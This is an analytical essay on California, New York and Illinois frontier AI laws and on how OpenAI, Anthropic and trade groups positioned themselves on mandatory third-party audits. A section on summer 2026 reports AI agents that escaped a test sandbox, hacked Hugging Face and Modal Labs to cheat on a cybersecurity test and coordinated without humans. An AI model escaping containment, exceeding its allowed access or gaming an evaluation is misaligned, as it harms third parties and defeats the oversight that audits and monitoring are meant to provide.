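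The clause fit awkwardly with the report it was meant to implement. The working group distinguished third-party evaluators from contractors, whom it called second parties, and valued third parties partly because they had no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. It envisioned thousands of outside people looking for risks. An auditor the developer selects and pays is arguably closer to the group's second party.

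Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 between the Appropriations Committee's hearing on 20 August and the next version of the bill, dated 2 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September version, does not list audits among the bill's provisions or give a reason for the change. By then legislators had also raised the revenue threshold for covered companies from $100 million to $500 million. In the final text, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

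| Date | Text | Audit requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | RAISE Act, as introduced in the Senate | Annual audit of compliance with the act, with a redacted report published |
| 3 June 2025 | RAISE Act, print A | Very probably still included |
| 9 June 2025 | RAISE Act, print B (passed 12 June, signed in December) | None |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | None |
| 17 July 2025 | SB 53 | Annual audit of compliance with the company's protocol, from 2030 |
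| 2 September 2025 | SB 53 | None |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53, as signed | None |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | None |

Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third-party evaluators, and both allow fines for a company that breaks its own published framework. But neither requires an outsider to check whether the company is following that framework. The state will learn of most breaches only if an employee reports them, the company discloses them or something goes visibly wrong.

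### OpenAI's letter and the European code

OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while the audit clause was still in SB 53. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed a parallel framework, such as the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane did not mention audits or name SB 53.

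Lehane and a public post by OpenAI (2025) repeated two arguments from the company's letter against SB 1047: that federal agencies have the relevant expertise and that state laws would form a patchwork. OpenAI counted about 1,000 state bills on AI that year. Lehane also argued that state laws would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them.

How much the proposal would have replaced depends on what the European code requires. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a company that signs must normally have qualified, independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, and give them enough access, information and time. The company can skip this outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been properly assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example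 through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code's external evaluation requirement is in some ways stronger than California's clause, because it applies to individual models and took effect before 2030. But an external evaluator under the code might test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, whereas an auditor under SB 53 would have checked whether the company ran the tests it had promised, acted on the results and secured its systems as described. A model could pass every external test while its developer ignored half of its own framework. The code leaves checks on the developer's conduct mainly to the company itself and the EU's AI Office, and calls for external assurance about the company's processes only where appropriate.

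The federal option would have been a weaker substitute. Lehane described OpenAI's commitment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, as covering evaluations of "national security-related capabilities". Those evaluations are also tests of models, and a company could have chosen the federal option without signing the European code. Lehane asked California to treat signing a framework or agreement as compliance, but he did not propose that the state check whether the company then kept to it.

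Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the code, and it was already working with CAISI. Its proposal would therefore have let OpenAI comply in California through commitments it had already made, and the audit clause would have had no practical effect on it. That looks more like accommodation than enthusiasm for outside checks. However, the letter is not good evidence that OpenAI got the clause deleted. Legislators removed it about three weeks later, but they did not adopt the broad exemption Lehane had asked for. SB 53 lets a company substitute federal rules only for incident reporting, and only if the state has designated those rules as equivalent or stricter.

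### What the other companies and associations said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, six days after the first version without audits. It said it would prefer federal rules but that development of powerful AI would continue whether or not Congress acted. Its statement also listed ways to improve regulation later, such as requiring more detail about developers' tests and letting regulators update the rules, but restoring the audits was not among them. Anthropic may have raised the matter privately, but its public statements give no sign that it tried to keep the audit requirement.

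Anthropic's endorsement still carried some risk. The Legislature had not yet voted, and Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, so Anthropic's support was probably not decisive, but the company could not have known the margins in advance. It also publicly broke with much of its industry.

On the other hand, the bill required little of Anthropic. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the bill would be a heavier burden on less prepared competitors, as SB 1047 would have been.

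Meta cautiously favoured SB 53, calling it a step towards balanced regulation and, after Newsom signed it, a positive step. Meta had refused to sign the European code in July, so it did not approve of every light framework. Google said little in public about the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists supporters and opponents as of 9 September, and no frontier developer appears on either side. It omits even Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill a day earlier, so the list is not a complete record of companies' positions.

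The trade associations took a clearer position. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, all appear as opponents of the final text, even though the audit requirement had been removed. In its submission against the bill, the Chamber of Progress, another industry association, objected to the definition of catastrophic risk, the burden of planning for speculative misuse and the danger of disclosing too much. It did not mention audits. If they dropped the clause to win over the associations, legislators got no visible result. Legislators may instead have been thinking of the governor, the cost or the shortage of auditors.

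Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act at first. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position on the bill, and worried that multimillion-dollar fines for minor breaches could hurt smaller companies. This objection was weak, as Gounardes pointed out, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power. The audit requirement had already been removed by then, so Clark's hesitation cannot have been about audits.

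When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for federal legislation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. OpenAI said it still preferred a single national standard but was pleased that New York's rules would resemble California's. The act would mostly repeat duties the two companies already had in California.

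### The subpoenas

OpenAI was also in a legal fight with some of SB 53's supporters. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He made the subpoena public in October, saying that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

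Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, defended the subpoena. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

Kwon's explanation is plausible but does not cover everything OpenAI requested. A company facing a wealthy rival in court may legitimately ask whether that rival is paying for the briefs filed against it. A request for messages with legislators about a safety bill goes well beyond that, and Encode denied that Musk funded it. At least seven nonprofit groups reported receiving subpoenas, including The Midas Project, a watchdog that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring but had not joined Musk's case. Its founder, Tyler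 Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to. Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, all appear on the Senate's list of SB 53's supporters.

Some people inside OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that saying so might put his career at risk.

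The subpoenas weaken the case that OpenAI's friendly words about SB 53 showed strong commitment, because a company eager for the bill to succeed would have had good reason to avoid subpoenaing a sponsor in the last weeks of the session. OpenAI may have been indifferent to the bill, or so absorbed by the Musk case that it did not care about the side effects. The subpoenas are not direct evidence of its view of audits.

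### Praise for a weakened law

A company's praise for a law that has lost its audit requirement does not show that the company wanted the requirement removed. Encode and the Secure AI Project continued to support SB 53 after it lost its audit requirement, and Gounardes did the same with the RAISE Act. They evidently thought a weaker law was better than none, and a company could sincerely think so too.

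Praise of this kind is still weak evidence of commitment, because a company acting strategically can more easily endorse a law once a burdensome clause has been removed. Statements made after a governor has signed are the weakest evidence, since the company can no longer affect the outcome and gains nothing by complaining. These include Meta's most favorable comments on SB 53 and both companies' comments on the RAISE Act in December. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 deserves more weight because it came before the vote. However, it shows support for mandatory transparency, and Anthropic's attitude to mandatory audits in 2025 remains largely unknown. Anthropic had already committed itself to compliance reviews, so asking for an audit requirement starting in 2030 would have added little to its burden.

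Whether supporters later try to restore the clause is a better way to tell the two kinds apart. Gounardes tried on 15 May 2026, when he introduced a bill to add annual third-party verification to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would check whether a developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were proper and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, they could choose only from verifiers accredited by the state.

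In 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This request is better evidence of whether its support is genuine than its praise for the law in 2025, because the company was asking for a duty that legislators had already agreed not to impose on it.

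## Illinois in 2026: from a liability bill to the first audit law

Illinois legislators kept the kind of audit requirement that their counterparts in California and New York had removed. OpenAI supported their bill about five weeks after backing a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

### The liability bill

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed the earlier bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. It would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first was a safety and security protocol, which the developer had to follow until it released the model. The second was a transparency report, published at release, that summarised the risk assessments and what the developer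 had done about any risks it found.

The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill therefore offered developers protection from liability for much the same disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

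Suppose a company carelessly leaves an obvious test out of its protocol, and its model then helps a terrorist kill 500 people. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims' families could argue that a careful company would have run the test. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness or intent, or show that the company had broken its own protocol. Two law professors criticised the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior said that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get nearly total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

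The bill did not require an audit. In its protocol, a developer only had to state whether and how outsiders would assess the risks. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Lehane had asked California to accept the same two substitutes in August 2025, and OpenAI could probably have qualified through either.

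OpenAI's support became widely known around 10 April, when *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed a report by Wired. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses.

Anthropic announced its opposition within a week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, said that good legislation should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, given the exceptions for intent and recklessness. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable for severe harm to children. Representative Daniel Didech's House bill, the *Artificial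 Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, required the same kind of plan and also required third-party audits of large developers. The Senate bill probably required audits too, in which case Anthropic was already backing compulsory audits in April.

SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition went against its narrow financial interest. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. The opposition was at least consistent with Anthropic's 2024 proposal that developers share liability if a defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

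### OpenAI's explanation

Legislators revived a dormant 2025 bill, SB 315, on 7 May. Four days later Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with a frontier safety bill requiring an annual audit. The Senate Executive Committee backed the amendment 13–0 on 13 May.

In written testimony that week, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators that the company did not support SB 3444's liability protection. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the account published in Transformer. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach and a path towards national standards. The company had been "silent" on the liability clause, and some people took that as an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

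This explanation does not match SB 3444 very well. The liability protection was the bill's central provision. Developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted that protection, so without it the bill would have required almost nothing. OpenAI could also have asked for an amendment in April, when its spokesperson was defending the bill's approach to reporters. The part about national standards is more believable, because SB 3444 recognized other frameworks, as OpenAI had wanted California to do.

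OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting SB 315. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the company cited the effort to create a national standard for the most capable models and the worst potential harms. This explains its support for most of the bill, which *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes as closely tracking the California and New York laws. It does not explain support for the audit requirement, the most important departure from those laws, because a company that cared only about uniformity would have asked Illinois to delete it.

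The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. SB 3444 never received a committee vote, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Even SB 3444's sponsor, Cunningham, voted for SB 315 in committee and later co-sponsored it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

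### What SB 315 requires

The law puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These companies train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

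- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk.

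An outside auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with this part of the law. The auditor looks at whether the framework covers the ten matters and whether the company followed it and published the required reports on new models. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power, and so could report that nobody in charge of safety can delay a launch. But if the company has defined a danger threshold and kept to it, the law gives the auditor no basis for finding a violation on the grounds that the threshold is too high.

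The law bans fees that depend on the audit's result and forbids the developer and the auditor it chooses from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors, and the law does not expressly stop an audit firm from selling other services to the same client. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the law does not define the term.

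The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The law does not specify who writes the summary.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Anthropic supported the bill, although in 2024 it had asked California to allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours.

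Only the Attorney General can seek the main penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the law if it fails to hire an auditor or fails to follow its own framework. However, it does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the state cannot halt a model because of a bad report.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements and paying fees towards its administration. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file a statement or correct false information in one. The framework and audit duties start a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Because the law sets no deadline for completing an audit, the first published report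 could appear well into 2028 or later.

### What changed in ten days

The audit clause was already in the bill when OpenAI endorsed it, so the endorsement did not put it there. Legislators then rewrote it. The main differences between the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, and the text the Senate passed on 21 May are these:

| Subject | 11 May | 21 May |
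|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Who can audit | No qualifications stated | Demonstrated competence, no financial interest, fee independent of the result |
| What the auditor reports | Any identified instance of noncompliance | Material deviations, with an explanation |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and require review on its premises |
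| What state officials can see on request | The report, minus only what federal law protects | The report, minus whatever the developer may redact for the public |
| Use of equivalent federal rules | For incident reporting | For the whole law, but only if the federal rules require equivalent audits |

The new rules on auditors were a clear improvement. At the 13 May hearing, the Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor, which was true of the version he was discussing. The last change in the table also favours audits, since a company cannot avoid the Illinois audit requirement by citing a federal rule without one. This protection would not help if Congress displaced the state law altogether, as a federal bill proposes.

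The state's reduced access to the report is the most serious loss. Under the earlier text, officials could have compared nearly the whole report with the public version and judged whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Now the company can withhold the same passages from officials and the public, although the Attorney General could presumably still demand them in a lawsuit. Limiting the report to material deviations spares companies embarrassment over trivial mistakes, but it also lets an auditor paid by the company decide what is trivial.

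Schweikert reports that the amendments reflected requests from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants AI regulation. Capitol News Illinois names the same four in its report on the House vote. OpenAI is not on either list, and neither source reports who asked for which change. The security restrictions are the kind of thing a developer would want, and the auditor qualifications address Curran's complaint, but nobody has publicly claimed responsibility for the delay or the loss of state access. Anthropic did take part in negotiations that weakened some parts of the audits and strengthened others, but it would be unfair to say that it supported the bill while weakening its audits.

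### The opponents and the silent companies

On 20 May, after legislators had added the auditor qualifications, TechNet was still objecting that audits would involve subjective judgements without national standards to guide them. This objection would be stronger if auditors had to judge whether a company's framework was adequate. Checking whether the company follows its own framework is more definite, unless the company has written it vaguely. But auditors still need judgement to assess internal controls and decide whether a company has "substantially complied", and auditors of AI developers have little shared practice to draw on.

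Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that startups with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. The audit duty does not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so this was a weak argument against the audits. It was a slightly stronger argument against the duties to publish reports on new models and to report incidents, which also apply to smaller frontier developers. Kudon also warned that a small company adapting someone else's large model might fall under the definition, and that $500 million would soon not be much money in AI.

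He also argued that Illinois was breaking the principle of three states following one framework. OpenAI had used this argument to call for harmonised rules, and he was using it against a bill that OpenAI supported.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, and the Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 53 in 2025 even after it lost its audit clause. An audit requirement gave them another reason to object.

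Schweikert names Meta only as a company the bill would cover, and mentions no statement from Google, Microsoft or xAI. All four could leave the argument to others and did nothing visible to help, though this does not show that they opposed audits. Their silence makes the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat more informative, because the pressure in Springfield was evidently not strong enough to make every large developer speak.

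### Was the law going to pass anyway?

Illinois was likely to pass some law on frontier AI in 2026. California and New York had already passed similar ones, federal legislation had stalled, and Illinois had banned AI therapy the year before. All 13 members of the Executive Committee, from both parties, backed the first version of SB 315.

It was less certain that the law would include audits. Legislators in the two other states had removed them, and Transformer reported that New York's did so because of industry opposition. Curran's criticism suggests that Illinois Republicans might have accepted a bill without them. The lopsided votes in May don't show whether audits would have survived without developers' support, because OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill before either chamber voted. Their endorsements made it hard for opponents to claim that the industry found audits unworkable,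 and probably did more to protect the audit clause than to secure the bill's passage.

By this reasoning OpenAI did something useful, whatever its motive, but the timing fits strategic accommodation better than a change of belief. In April it backed a bill with generous terms. That bill provoked outrage and did not advance, and OpenAI then backed the one that was advancing. An insincere company would have had good reason to do the same, to repair its reputation and gain some influence over the law it was going to get. Niedermeyer also said that people had misread OpenAI's earlier position, not that the company had learned something new about the dangers.

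But OpenAI went further than it had to, since it could have dropped SB 3444 and then kept quiet like Google or Microsoft. It may have been willing to accept an audit to get a common state standard, or some people inside the company may have wanted audits for their own sake.

Anthropic's timing was better, since it had backed a stronger bill and opposed the liability protection in April, before SB 315 had its new text. Its positions in the two months were also consistent. However, it had already committed to compliance reviews, so Illinois's legal requirement was fairly close to what it had promised.

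### What the audit costs a developer

The direct costs are the auditor's fee, staff time and a share of the state's administrative expenses. These are unlikely to be large for a company that trains frontier models. The possible fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company exactly at the revenue threshold, and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The percentages are far lower for the largest developers.

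The audit matters more because it makes breaches easier to discover. A developer will probably use the same framework in California and New York, so the attorneys general of those states could also learn of a deviation from a report published in Illinois. Even if all three states fined the developer, the maximum fines for a first violation would total only about $3 million.

Lawsuits could cost much more. SB 315 does not let private citizens sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If a model contributed to a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use an earlier audit report to show that the company knew it was ignoring its own safeguards. SB 3444 would have removed much of this risk for companies that met its conditions. By moving from SB 3444 to SB 315, OpenAI accepted a legal risk it had recently supported limiting, though it was unlikely to get the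 protection it gave up.

A developer can reduce all of these costs by promising less. It may rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Competitors, journalists and employees can then see if it has weakened its commitments, which is some deterrent. But an auditor has more opportunities to find a breach of a detailed, demanding framework than of a vague one, so the audit costs less for developers that commit to less.

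### OpenAI's support after the signing

On 15 July, nine days after Pritzker signed the law, Lehane (2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and "independent, objective audits" as three core elements that other states should adopt, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He also wanted federal law to require audits. His letter to Newsom eleven months earlier had not mentioned audits. Asking for more such laws is better evidence of genuine commitment than praising a finished one, because it invites more states to impose the duty on OpenAI.

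Lehane set limits on the invitation. He described Illinois's contribution as independent verification of "key disclosures", which is narrower than the law, because the auditor must also check what the company did. He also warned states against "mission creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. A company could hold this view because federal agencies have more expertise and access to classified information. The view would also suit a company that wanted state auditors to confirm that it had followed its plan without evaluating the plan itself.

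## OpenAI's change of position in summer 2026

Six days after Lehane urged other states and Congress to require audits, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Over the next seven weeks, OpenAI asked California for a stricter safety law, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed three California bills that deal with audits. Lehane attributed this partly to a jump in what AI models can do. But OpenAI also had to consider its damaged reputation, its worried workforce and its competitors.

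### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made the disclosure on 21 July. Its agents had escaped from a locked environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies to get a better score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and another was the cloud company Modal Labs. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models exploited a security vulnerability and were looking for information that would help them cheat. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, with no human involved.

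Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. In August the company announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of the incidents triggered the reporting requirement in SB 53, which generally covers a loss of control only if it leads to injury or damage. OpenAI revealed the breach voluntarily.

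An annual compliance audit would probably not have prevented the incident, because the agents escaped through a vulnerability that OpenAI presumably didn't know about. But Constantin describes a breakout that went on for months before the hack. If OpenAI's framework had promised close monitoring of models during tests, an auditor with access to system logs might have noticed that the monitoring was inadequate. So the incident is a reasonable argument for audits, but a better one for continuous monitoring.

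### The July petition

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories' one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

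The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates their position. They did not mention audits either. The closest they came was saying that society may need to buy time to "strengthen oversight". An international agreement on pace would need someone to check that companies were complying, and outside auditors could do some of that work, but the signatories left this open. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

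By that evening, according to a count quoted by thezvi, the signatories included 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are rough because the workforce sizes come from LinkedIn. OpenAI's percentage also understates the letter's significance there, because the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the head of safety, Saachi Jain, signed.

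In September 2024, employees who supported SB 1047 contradicted their employers. This time OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The letter is therefore hard to treat as pressure from staff on reluctant management.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

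On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53. The team wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wanted the monitoring duty to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened to Hugging Face. A model that escaped its test environment but did nothing to another company would apparently not count. The definition would have covered the one kind of accident OpenAI had already admitted to, and admitting to it again would have done the company little harm.

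The monitoring would have been a greater burden. OpenAI said its new safeguards had needed "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal duty would have made it harder to drop those safeguards later, when the publicity had faded but the delays were still expensive. This makes the August request better evidence of commitment than a statement of general support.

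However, neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a request to restore the audit clause that legislators had deleted from SB 53 in 2025. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would have monitored its own models. OpenAI also made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, which left very little time to act on it.

### The statement of 9 September

In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, after delaying it over cybersecurity concerns. About a week later it published Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal. The proposed rules would include common requirements for testing and independent assessment, and apply only to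 the few well-resourced companies developing the most capable models.

OpenAI's position changed more on state laws. In 2024 and 2025 it had repeatedly warned about a patchwork of state rules, but Lehane now wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted. He added that harmonising their laws did not mean freezing the requirements. He still preferred federal rules for technical assessments, because the assessments involve sensitive information and need consistent standards for assessors.

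He also endorsed four California bills. One of them, AB 1864, concerns the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The other three deal with audits:

| Bill | What it does about audits | Who has new duties | OpenAI's earlier position | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Lets the state designate independent assessors | The state and the assessors | Not endorsed | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them | The state and the auditors | Not endorsed | 9 September |
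| SB 1119 | Requires independent child safety audits | Operators of companion chatbots | Support signalled shortly before | 10 September |

All four bills had already passed the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records a 67 to 6 Assembly vote for SB 813 on 30 August, and no senator voted against the final text that day. The bill went to Newsom on the afternoon of 8 September, and he signed it the next day, the same day OpenAI published its endorsement. Newsom could have vetoed the bills, as he had vetoed SB 1047, and OpenAI may have told his office privately what it thought. But OpenAI's public support came too late to help in the legislature and probably made no difference to Newsom's decision.

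### SB 813 and the choice to be assessed

The 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation designated by the Attorney General had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

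In June the bill was still fairly ambitious. The commission would have published minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for companies that wanted to show they did better. An IVO applying the advanced standards would have examined whether a developer's precautions were adequate and whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the system's purpose, but this adequacy assessment would have been voluntary for developers.

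The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, omits the commission and the two sets of standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it is assessing, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

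The law expressly rules out any requirement that developers hire an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. Some coverage was less clear about this. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), for instance, refers to California's "new audit requirements".

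A developer could still have reasons to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. A company could therefore use an assessment to argue that it had been careful, but this is a much smaller reward than the immunity in the 2025 bill. Large customers or insurers might also start asking for assessments. The public would learn little directly, because the annual reports that IVOs must send to the state describe their methods and funding, not their findings about particular companies.

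OpenAI seems to have taken no earlier public position on the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the organisations that had registered support or opposition by 1 July, and OpenAI is not among them. TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, objecting that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The final text addressed this objection by replacing the commission with an agency advised by working groups. By the time OpenAI endorsed SB 813, the bill had lost the part that came closest to judging whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

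### AB 1405 and who may call themselves an auditor

Critics of audits often object that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 addresses this weakness. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out covered audits. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The act also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

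This could become important if California ever requires audits of frontier developers. SB 53 does not currently require them, so the register will hardly affect a developer that never hires an auditor.

Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had opposed AB 1405 in a letter arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and that auditors should have certification, clear standards and legal accountability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this as a sign that the main obstacle to audit laws was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in audits. That reading is generous, because the associations were opposing a bill meant to build such a framework. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed both AB 1405 and SB 813, arguing that California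 would be creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

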